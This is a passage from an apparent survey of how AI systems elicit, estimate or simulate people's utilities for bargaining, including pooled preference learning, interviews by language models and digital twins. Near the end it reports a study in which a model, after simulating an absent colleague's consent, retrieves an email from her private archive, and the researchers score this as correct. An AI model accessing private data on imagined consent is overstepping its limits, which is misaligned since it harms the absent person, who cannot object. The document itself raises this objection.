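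Pooling people's comparisons does more harm when a minority cares much more than the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but if everyone answers consistently, 80% of the comparisons go against it, and the same would be true if the minority gained 1,000.

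Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the share of comparisons each would win if every pair came up equally often. This is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averaging the percentiles. The ranking therefore depends on which responses people compare. Ana and Ben's three contracts have the same Borda count. If they also compare each one with the old contract, the standard and basic contracts win 67% of their comparisons and the premium one wins 58%, because Ben likes it no better than the old contract.

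These figures assume that Ana and Ben always choose the contract they prefer. If their answers instead have noise of 0.13 on their own utility scales, the three-way tie disappears even without the old contract. The standard contract then wins 60% of its comparisons, the basic one 46% and the premium one 44%. Ana picks premium over standard only 73% of the time, while Ben picks standard over premium 96% of the time, so his stronger preference counts for more. Noisy answers therefore carry some information about intensity, even without the respondents' names.

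That information is sometimes enough to rank responses by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training produces the correct ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from unlabelled comparisons.

Designers can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In their dataset, some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When the models were trained on one kind of judgment at a time, differences between responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they were trained on both, the figure was 53%. A designer can take a wide range as a sign that a response divides people,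 but can't tell from it who favors the response and who doesn't.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by *distortion*, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own BTL model with the same noise. A parameter β measures how reliable the answers are. If each person makes one unlabelled comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

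(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited data.

| β | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The problem gets worse as people's answers become more reliable, because the answers then depend less on the size of the difference in utility. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each other response, but A wins only 50.1% of its comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove the limit with a similar population, choosing the group sizes so that every pair splits exactly evenly. If the data recorded who made each comparison, the difference in intensity between the groups would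 be obvious, since the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority rejects it only 62% of the time.

Ordinary reward-model training can do worse than this limit. Its distortion grows at least in proportion to β when β is large, and can grow exponentially if training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. For example, suppose nearly all comparisons involve response C, so the scores of A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. If a tiny minority loves B, B may beat C more often than A does and get the higher score, even though most people prefer A to B. If the original chatbot almost never produces C, the trained chatbot is left with A and B, and training favours B.

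*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a lottery over responses that no other permitted lottery beats in more than half of the pooled comparisons. The method is named for the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which this lottery is, and doesn't use Nash's bargaining solution.

Distortion can be low for the whole population even when some group gets a bad result. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore use the information a chatbot has about its users to give different groups different lotteries. A user can belong to several groups, and each group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population.

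They tested it with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Learning from pooled comparisons therefore served that group worse than choosing at random. Brodkey and colleagues can give different people different coffees, but Ana and Ben still need a compromise because their system can work for only one of them at a time.

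### The sign estimator

According to *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), ordinary training gives the most weight to people who are least sure of their answers. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that feature differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their answers.

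Suppose Ana's typical utility difference is one unit of her noise. If all her preferences become ten times as strong, her effect on the average less than doubles, and another tenfold increase adds less than 2%. Under Aouad and colleagues' assumptions, the effect of people with extremely strong preferences levels off but doesn't vanish, although they write that training ends up ignoring these people.

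Their alternative, the *sign estimator*, fits utilities to predict the chosen response as often as possible, ignoring the size of the predicted difference. In effect, it follows the majority on each pair. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always favours the response with the higher average utility, so it ranks responses correctly.

Symmetry is a strong assumption when a minority cares much more than the majority. Aouad and colleagues illustrate the problem with ordinary training using a population in which 70% slightly prefer a response and 30% strongly object to it. That response wins just over half of the comparisons, so the sign estimator would choose it too.

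The sign estimator did better than ordinary training on a population that wasn't built to be symmetric. Aouad and colleagues had a language model predict the choices of 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. The ranking learned with the sign estimator disagreed with the true average on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for ordinary training. The estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups by their answers. But it recovers only an average person's preferences, so in bargaining it could at most estimate the average preferences within each party, if the parties were groups.

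### Training with a separate reward for each party

Zhong and colleagues keep the parties apart until a chosen rule combines them. Their method has four steps:

1. Record which party made each comparison. A party can be one person or a group.
2. Give each party m its own BTL model with the reward R = θₘ·φ + C₀. Here φ is a list of d features of a response, θₘ shows how much the party cares about each feature, and C₀ is a constant. The parties' lists θₘ all combine the same r underlying directions, with r much smaller than d. Fit all the parties together, so that everyone's comparisons help to find these directions.
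3. Draw a *confidence set* around each party's estimate, which contains every θₘ that remains plausible given the comparisons.
4. For each policy (a rule that picks a response to every prompt), find the lowest Nash product that any combination of plausible values would give. Choose the policy for which this lowest product is highest.

The last step is pessimistic so that the system doesn't choose a policy just because the data say little about it.

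If each party makes n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d·r²·ln d / M + ln(M/δ)) / n],

where M is the number of parties. The shortfall is in the geometric mean of the parties' rewards, which is the Mth root of the Nash product. C* is large if the comparisons tell us little about the responses that the best policy would choose. The same bound holds if designers maximize the average reward or the lowest one instead.

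Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Having many parties also helps. With 4,000 features, three shared directions, 1,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the sum in the round brackets is about 320, compared with about 4,000 if we estimated each party's rewards separately. With only Ana and Ben, sharing doesn't help. Two parties can reveal at most two directions, and even then the bound is weaker than the one for separate estimates.

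Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 24 simulated parties with three kinds of preferences, half of whom made twice as many comparisons as the others. The method came closer to the best Nash product than separate estimates did. Pooled training stayed far from the best Nash product however much data it had, even when every party had equal weight. So the gap came from losing the labels, not just from some parties answering more often. The simulated parties followed the BTL model exactly and answered honestly, which real annotators may not do.

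### The missing disagreement point

Comparisons can't determine the constant C₀, and Zhong and colleagues choose a value that puts the zero below anything a party could get. That zero doesn't depend on what happens if the parties fail to agree, so it isn't a disagreement point.

A wrong zero also brings back the problem of different noise scales, which the Nash solution normally avoids. Suppose Ana and Ben each value every hour equally, but Ben answers twice as noisily. Their estimated utilities are x for Ana and (1 − x)/2 for Ben, where x is Ana's share of the time. If the zeros are correct, the Nash solution still gives each of them half. If we add 1 to both utilities, the product becomes

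(1 + x) × (1.5 − x/2),

which is highest at x = 1. Ana gets all of the system's time because Ben was careless.

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe a bargaining version that subtracts a separate zero from each party's reward, but their algorithm doesn't estimate those zeros. A designer could estimate them by including "no agreement" among the options that parties compare. The model would then estimate each party's gain over no agreement, and C₀ would cancel. The parties' highest attainable gains would also give the ideal point for the KS solution. The comparisons would need to be close enough that people sometimes choose each option, since the BTL model exaggerates differences when one option is plainly worse.

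### Rewards inferred from behaviour

An AI system can also try to infer what Ana wants from what she does. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it looks for rewards that would make her behaviour the best available to her. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits anything she does, because all her options would then be equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless for bargaining:

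| Change to Ana's rewards | Her best behaviour | Nash and KS solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all of them by 10 | same | same |
| Add 5 to every outcome, including no agreement | same | same |
| Add 5 to every agreement but leave no agreement at 0 | same | can change |
| Add 5 whenever she opens a file and subtract 5 whenever she closes it | same, if every course of action ends with the file closed | same, if every outcome, including no agreement, also starts with it closed |
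| Change the gaps between outcomes but not their order | same, if her actions have certain results | can change |

The last change is the most damaging. Suppose Ana always chooses A over B and B over C. If A is worth 1 to her and C is worth 0, B could be worth 0.9 or 0.1. Ben values A, B and C at 0, ½ and 1, and both get 0 without an agreement. The Nash solution is B if B is worth 0.9 to Ana, but a coin toss between A and C if B is worth 0.1 to her. Observing more of her choices between outcomes without risk won't show which value is right.

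A person's choices under risk would help us measure how intense her preferences are. Her mistakes would too, if we assume that she makes them as the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model predicts. But both methods have the same problems that interviewers face when they use gambles and repeated choices.

### When one person has several priorities

Even labelled comparisons can mislead if a person judges decisions by several priorities at once, which researchers call *internal pluralism*. Suppose Ana wants the system to help the sickest patients in her clinic first, but also wants every ward to get its turn. To her, whether the children's ward should get the next hour depends partly on how many hours it has already had. If a question shows only two patients' requests, her answers can't reveal that she cares about turns. The same problem arises with proportionality and equal treatment, which concern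 the whole pattern of decisions.

Other priorities do appear in single comparisons but favor different options. When a very sick patient competes with a ward that has waited all week, Ana may be unable to decide. If the interviewer insists on an answer, she may pick each option about half the time, and the BTL model will then give both the same utility. But being torn differs from being indifferent, because a slight improvement to either option would settle the matter if Ana were indifferent but may not if she is torn.

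A formal model of internal pluralism suggests that interviewers could learn someone's preferences accurately with considerably fewer questions if they let the person say that they can't decide. Those answers would also show the interviewer where to ask directly about the person's priorities. The Nash and KS solutions would still need a utility for each option, so Ana would eventually have to say how much urgency should count against taking turns.

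## Can a language model elicit utilities by talking with people?

Ana might find it easier to talk through how she weighs urgency against taking turns than to rate it on a scale. A language model can hold that conversation, but it has to choose questions and determine when it has enough information. Researchers worked on both problems well before chatbots existed.

### Asking only what the decision needs

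Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, start from a probability distribution over the utilities a person might have, based on interviews with similar people. Their program then repeats four steps:

1. Find the decision with the highest expected utility, averaged over the utilities the person might have.
2. Estimate how much utility the person would lose on average if they followed this recommendation instead of the decision that is truly best for them. Stop if the loss is below a set threshold.
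3. Otherwise, choose the yes-or-no question about a gamble whose answer would improve the decision most on average.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

They tested the program on utilities that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests. The decision had 108 possible outcomes, but the program needed an average of two to four questions with a loose threshold and six to nine with a strict one. With the strict threshold, the women would lose at most 0.015 in utility on average by following its recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.087 in the worst case. The first question was typically far from the point where the woman would be indifferent, which makes a question easier to answer. But the program took its answers from the stored utilities, so the test left out the mistakes people make in live interviews.

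Wang and Boutilier's program in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each utility, instead of a probability distribution. The *regret* of a decision is the expected utility a person loses by taking it instead of the best one, and its *maximum regret* is the largest regret possible for any utilities within the bounds. The program recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret and stops when that maximum is acceptable.

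Wang and Boutilier first tried a program that asks the question whose worse answer would reduce the regret most. It often got stuck because every question had at least one answer that would not reduce the regret. A second program, which weighted the two answers by their probabilities, worked much better. Both programs look only one question ahead, so they can miss a question that reduces regret little by itself but makes a later question useful. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* accounts for this by treating the interview as a sequence of decisions, but this takes far more computation.

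### One update for Ana and Ben

These programs serve one person at a time, but the same reasoning applies to a bargain. Suppose the system can work on Ana's project, Ben's project or a joint one, and neither person gets anything without an agreement. Ana's utility is 1 for her own project, 0 for Ben's and an unknown u for the joint one. Ben's utility is 1 for his own project, 0 for Ana's and 0.5 for the joint one. The Nash solution is the joint project if u is above 0.5 and a coin toss between the two separate projects if u is below 0.5.

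If every u from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the joint project and the coin toss both have an expected Nash product of 0.25. The interviewer asks Ana whether she would rather have the joint project for certain or a coin toss between her project and Ben's. If she picks the joint project, u is at least 0.5 and averages 0.75, so the joint project's expected product rises to 0.375. If she picks the coin toss, the best expected product stays at 0.25. Her two answers are equally likely, so asking the question raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.3125 on average. Asking her to compare the joint project with an 80% chance of her own project would raise it only to 0.29.

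Choosing between the joint project and the coin toss without asking could have lost up to 0.25 of the product. After either answer to the first question, the maximum regret is zero, so the interviewer can stop without knowing whether u is 0.6 or 0.9.

The KS solution needs more questions. If u is above 0.5, it gives the joint project a chance of 1/(u + 0.5) and Ben's project the remaining chance. After Ana has chosen the joint project once, the joint project's chance could be anything from 67% to 100%. If she also prefers the joint project to a 75% chance of her own project, the range narrows to between 67% and 80%.

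An interviewer looking only for Ana's best outcome would ask neither question, because she prefers her own project whatever u is. In a bargain, the rule for when to stop asking has to depend on the compromise, so Ben's answers can make questions to Ana unnecessary. If Ben valued the joint project at 0, for example, the interviewer wouldn't need to ask Ana about it.

### From conversation to rules and weights

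The older programs need a designer to list the outcomes and write the questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced *generative active task elicitation (GATE)*, in which a language model writes the questions, interviews the user in an open-ended conversation, and then uses the transcript to make decisions for them. People can't fully introspect on their preferences, so a prompt they write alone tends to leave things out. The paper found that interviews overcame many of the problems of written prompts and examples. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combined language models with the probabilistic approach.

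A model given only a transcript still has to work out the person's preferences afresh for each decision. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), the model condenses the conversation into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." If its decisions get unexpectedly worse, the model can ask another question and revise the rules, but it keeps the revision only if accuracy on earlier decisions doesn't fall. The table shows how often, on average, several language models picked the action a user preferred in three sets of household and robot tasks.

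| Task set | No information about the user | GATE | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK | 50% | 64% | 83% |
| Housekeep | 28% | 34% | 48% |
| Mobile manipulation | 31% | 60% | 67% |

The rules did best in all three, but they include little information about how strong the user's preferences are. For example, "Prefer healthier options over indulgent ones" doesn't specify how much tastier an unhealthy snack must be before the user would choose it. To compute a bargain, the model would have to turn the conversation into weights or bounds on utilities.

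### A test with hidden utility tables

In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) come closer to this. They simulated 436 people with a stake in the start times of ten San Francisco schools, such as parents, principals and transport coordinators. A language model played each person using a private utility table, which gave weights to the start time of one school, to avoiding too many students starting at once, and to limiting changes from the current schedule. The simulated people could check any proposed schedule against their table but weren't supposed to reveal the numbers.

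A second language model interviewed the simulated people. It could fix or forbid a start time, change the weights on the two district-wide goals, cap either goal, or undo an earlier constraint. Ordinary optimization software then found the best schedule for those settings. The table shows how often the simulated people reached a schedule with their highest possible utility.

| | Vague speakers | Precise speakers | All |
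|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| One message, after instructions to share everything | 19% | 34% | 26% |
| Conversation | 57% | 73% | 65% |

On average, the conversations reached 93% of each person's highest utility, compared with 70% after one message. But the default schedule already gave 56%, and the simulated people had a checking tool that showed them when they had reached the best possible schedule, at which point the conversation ended. Real parents don't have this tool, so when they like a schedule, they can't tell whether a better one exists.

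Such an interview could help find the ideal point for the KS solution. Suppose Ana and Ben can reach any pair of utilities that sum to 1, and both get 0 without an agreement. If the interviewer finds only 93% of Ana's highest utility, the KS solution gives her 0.48 instead of 0.50. If it finds only 70%, she gets 0.41.

However, an interviewer can find Ana's best schedule without learning how much worse the others are. If it sets her school's start time at 9:30 and she is satisfied, it doesn't know whether 8:40 would be nearly as good or almost worthless to her. Drossman and colleagues scored the schedules, not the interviewer's estimate of the utility table. To calculate a compromise, the interviewer would need to keep asking questions after Ana had found her favourite.

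### Training models to ask better questions

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They took written profiles of film viewers and removed one piece of information at a time, starting with the most specific. Each time, a larger model wrote a question that would recover the missing information, and the model being trained learned to ask it. The trained model reconstructed the profiles of simulated viewers more accurately. The profiles list likes such as action and comedy, but usually not how much more the viewer likes one than another.

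In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model by rewarding it for what it learned from its questions. They hid up to 15 details from the description of a picture, and the model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description. Training raised the share of hidden details it recovered from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

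The trained model also helped real people, though the task was narrow. In a preregistered experiment, 76 participants tried to recreate pictures by describing them and answering questions. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, and the questions improved their descriptions about twice as much. They wrote longer answers but finished each picture about a minute and a half sooner.

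Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested their written rules with 30 people. The rules outperformed the methods they were compared with, and participants found the process less work than continually correcting the model.

Neither experiment measured cardinal utilities. In the picture task, the training reward gave every hidden detail equal weight. Hyk and Saisubramanian checked whether the model chose the preferred action, which may require only a ranking.

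### How the interviewer can change the answers

The questions can influence a person's utilities. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that the results of standard gambles depend on the order in which the interviewer offers different odds. A language model that chooses each question based on the last answer will ask people different sequences of questions, so some of the difference between Ana's and Ben's utilities may come from how they were interviewed.

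People may also agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. Suppose Ana prefers the coin toss, but has a 30% chance of saying yes when the model asks, "Would you prefer the joint project?" A program that treats her yes as a firm bound rules out the true value of u and can't recover it with later questions. If it allowed for the 30% chance, it would conclude only that u has a 77% chance of being above 0.5. The model could also ask the reverse, "Would you prefer the coin toss?" If Ana says yes to both questions, we learn nothing about u. If she says yes to the joint project and no to the coin toss, she prefers the joint project.

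A person can also accept a suggestion without understanding what it does. In one of Drossman and colleagues' conversations, an interviewer that wrote its own code offered to leave some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the interviewer stopped requiring a start time for one school. Interviewers limited to the fixed set of changes could not make this mistake.

Ana may not have a settled preference before the conversation. Drossman and colleagues note that people often discover which trade-offs they will accept only after seeing a concrete proposal. If so, the model's first proposal may help form the utilities that the conversation is meant to measure. Their simulated people had fixed utility tables, and the participants in the picture experiment could look at their target throughout, so neither study could detect this effect. Researchers could test for it by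 interviewing people twice with different opening proposals and comparing the resulting utilities.

### When words become numbers

Even if Ana's preferences are settled, a model can misread how strong they are. In the same conversation about school times, the principal asked whether the number of students starting at once could come down "just a little", and the interviewer reported that it had "greatly increased" the weight on spreading students out. A model can also lose precision. A participant in Hyk and Saisubramanian's experiment wanted to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the model wrote the rule as "after lunch".

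Suppose Ana says the joint project is "nearly as good" as her own. One model might record this as a utility of 0.8, and another as 0.95. The Nash solution is the joint project in both cases, but the KS solution gives it a 77% chance if the utility is 0.8 and a 69% chance if it is 0.95. A model could instead ask Ana whether she would give up the joint project for an 80% chance of her own. Her answer would be subject to the biases people have when choosing between gambles, but the number would come from her rather than from the model's interpretation of "nearly".

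### Knowing when to stop asking

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify when they have enough information to choose an option for a group. They wrote 4,320 problems about tasks such as allocating objects, scheduling meetings and choosing a shared apartment. In half of them, the model could already choose an acceptable option, even if it had incomplete information about people's preferences or the group's goal. In the other half, it had to ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint.

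GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 93% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it could already have acted. On a separate set of paired problems, Astra got both problems in a pair right 77% of the time, and this rose to 98% when Li and colleagues specified what each kind of response had to contain. Acting too soon was a smaller problem, but in a follow-up where models had to ask or propose a change before choosing, Claude-5-Sonnet often chose an option before it had received a reply.

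Pranav M R and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their trained models. When the models could choose when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. Their task was more open-ended because the model wasn't told what was missing, whereas Li and colleagues stated the possible preferences and constraints.

Li and colleagues' preference problems hid one comparison in a ranking, so they don't show whether a model can judge when cardinal utilities are precise enough. Designers could leave that judgment to a program like Wang and Boutilier's and use the language model only to ask questions and translate the answers into bounds on utilities. For Ana and Ben's three projects, the program would stop after one answer under the Nash solution and continue under the KS solution. But if the language model mistranslated Ana's answer, the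 program would stop at the wrong compromise.

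## Can a language model estimate a person's utilities without asking?

Designers may want a language model to estimate people's utilities without interviewing them if a party is away or there are too many people to question. The model could work from a demographic description, a record of what the person has said before, or their moves in a negotiation.

Accurate group averages aren't enough to compute a bargain between individuals. If Ana and Ben have the same age, job and home town, a model given only these facts has no basis for assigning them different utilities. It would then compute a compromise between two identical sets of average utilities, even if Ana and Ben want different things.

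### Demographic descriptions

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) created 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, received the participant's attributes, such as country and personal values, and answered 15 attitude questions in that person's place.

The attributes explained only 19% of the variation in people's real answers, so a perfect prediction based on the attributes would have a correlation of about 0.44 with those answers. The models' predictions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the real answers. Their correlations with the average answer that Suchecki and Florès estimated for people with the same attributes were much higher, at 0.59 and 0.55.

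The attributes also produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. In a bargain, two people with different attributes would tend to look further apart than they are, and two with the same attributes would look almost identical. Running the model several times doesn't restore the missing differences, because the variation between runs was 12% of the variation among real people that their attributes left unexplained.

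Such estimates are more useful when the parties are groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a simulation that got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. To compute a bargain between two groups, we would also need to know the size of the differences.

### Digital twins

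A *digital twin* is a model that answers as a particular person, based on detailed information about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey as that person. The table shows how often the model chose the person's own answer in the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

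| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer achieved 75% of people's own consistency, and adding demographics barely improved on that. Using the interview and survey together raised the figure to about 92%, closing two-thirds of the remaining gap. A model that was also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached about 95%. An earlier version of the study became known for reaching 85%.

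The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. These decisions are closer to the choices from which we would estimate utilities, but the interview and survey didn't improve predictions of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values but not how people act on those values when money is at stake.

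A harder test used the *Twin-2K-500* dataset (Toubia, 2025), which contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions, including economic preferences and a pricing survey. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and put the same questions to digital twins built from those answers. The average correlation between person and twin was 0.20. The twins' answers differed from the person's by an average of 25.2% of the scale, compared with 25.4% for twins given only demographics and 26.6% for a model given no information about the person.

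With a correlation of 0.20, knowing the twin's answer reduces the typical error by only about 2% compared with predicting the average for everyone. In Wakker and Deneffe's investment experiment, the trade-off midpoints had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between people, so a twin with this correlation would reduce the typical error from 13 points to 12.7.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, did better with twins of 500 people from a long-running German panel, reaching a correlation of 0.59 at best. That would reduce the 13 points to 10.5. But they tested the twins on 183 questions held back from the same panel, while Peng and colleagues used new studies, which may explain much of the difference. A dispute over an AI system's time is probably more like the new studies.

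Noise in people's own answers also limits these correlations. If a gamble question has a reliability of 0.33, as investment choices did in the panels that Bagaïni and colleagues analysed, even predictions based on Ana's true utility would have a correlation of only 0.57 with her answers.

The twins' estimates of group averages in the 19 studies were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten people.

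### Prices, patience and risk

Market researchers have tested language models on willingness to pay (WTP), often with *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between products with different features. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes the method's basic purpose as estimating how much each feature is worth to each individual. According to *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), simulated participants often match broad average patterns in such experiments but are much less reliable for individual choices, effect sizes and differences between subgroups.

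Kinzinger and Hartmann summarize an early study by Brand and colleagues, in which GPT models often got people's willingness to pay (WTP) badly wrong or gave it the wrong sign. Training the models on people's choices in the same product category corrected the sign and rough size, but the models still couldn't reflect differences between demographic groups. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that in one test with laptops, GPT-3.5's estimates for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of people's actual WTP. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so newer models may do better.

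If the model misjudged the value of every feature by the same proportion, the error would cancel in a bargaining solution. But if it valued storage at 64% of its worth to her and memory at 90%, it would overstate the value of memory relative to storage by 41%, and that error would not cancel.

The largest comparison of language models with people on patience and risk-taking covers 67,201 people in 74 countries who answered the Global Preference Survey. Suchecki and Florès report that Chen and colleagues ran this comparison in 2026 and found systematic but modest agreement between models and individuals. The models reproduced most differences between demographic groups, but only about half of the cultural differences. Goli and Singh have also used language models to predict individuals' time preferences.

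### Are the errors larger for some people?

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues found similar gaps when the model had only demographics, but most of them shrank when it also had interviews and survey answers. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups, in percentage points.

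| Groups by | Demographics | Interview and survey | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The remaining gaps are no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answer. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews without survey answers widened the gap by race by 1.8 points.

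These differences matter most when a designer has a detailed record for one party and only a short description of the other. If the system has Ben's past conversations but only Ana's age and occupation, it will bargain for what Ben wants and, on Ana's behalf, for what people like her usually want.

### Reading priorities from a negotiation

If Ana and Ben have already exchanged offers, a model could try to infer their utilities from the dialogue. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Each agent's utility was a weighted sum with randomly drawn weights. In some trials, an agent received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

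Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the priorities an agent attributed to its partner in its reasoning were among the partner's true top five and had the right direction. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time. But these buyers had been given the list of priorities, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well agents infer priorities from dialogue.

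The uninformed agents are a better test, but they did only somewhat better than chance. Some of that success required no dialogue, because any buyer could have guessed that the seller always wanted a higher price. The partners were also models with fixed weights, whereas people may bluff about what they want.

Agents didn't get better deals when they knew the other side's priorities. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller's average utility fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the best outcome. The seller tended to give the buyer what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring both agents to plan a trade before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern for informed sellers.

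A mediator that computes a bargaining solution doesn't need to haggle, so this failure wouldn't prevent it from using well-estimated priorities. But inferring those priorities from the agents' offers or deals may mislead it, because the final price depended strongly on the first price either agent proposed and only weakly on how much they cared about price.

A correct ranking of a person's priorities may not be enough to compute the bargaining outcome. In the earlier example with three contracts, Ana cares most about waiting time, then files, then cost. Suppose a model learns only this order, and everything else about her and Ben is known. The Nash solution is the standard contract for any weights that fit this order, but the chance of the basic contract in the KS lottery could be anywhere from zero to 31%, when the correct figure is 15%.

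### Simulating the whole bargain

Levine and colleagues propose that a model could imagine everyone affected by a decision and work out what they would agree to. Their prompt for this *virtual bargaining* has four steps:

1. List everyone involved.
2. List the possible actions, including new ones that might benefit everyone.
3. Simulate a negotiation in which all of them are present, even those who can't be reached. They have perfect information and unlimited time, and their decision sets no precedent.
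4. Recommend what they would agree to.

The prompt also tells the model to treat the result as the moral answer and to ignore its other assumptions about rights and virtue.

In one test case, an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who is travelling and can't be reached. The email would save a project that brings her team $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. DeepSeek-R1 left the archive alone both when it answered without guidance and when it followed rules. When it simulated the negotiation, it concluded that Chloe would probably consent, and retrieved the email. The researchers had marked retrieving it as the correct answer.

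The study tested four models on 240 cases about AI agents. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, and in the rest it would benefit only the rule-breaker and cause serious harm. Virtual bargaining was almost always right in both kinds of case but produced the most text. Following rules produced less text and worked in the harmful cases, but it often failed when breaking the rule would benefit everyone. When a prompt let the models choose between the two methods, they mostly saved virtual bargaining for the harder cases, so accuracy and the amount of text both fell between those of the two methods.

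The test was easier than real disputes because each story stated what everyone stood to gain or lose, so the models didn't have to discover these interests before weighing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models tested, had helped write the cases. Nobody asked people in Chloe's position whether they would have agreed.

The best argument for virtual bargaining is that absent people might otherwise have no influence. It is also cheap, whereas Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Levine and colleagues would still keep real negotiation in some cases, and consider it particularly important for new situations with many parties.

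The main argument against simulating an absent person is that the person can't correct the model. In an interview, Ben could notice that two of his answers conflict and revise one, but Chloe has no chance to mention that her archive also contains messages about her health. The assistant simulating Chloe also works for the project's director, who gains if the simulated Chloe agrees.

### When the model's own preferences leak in

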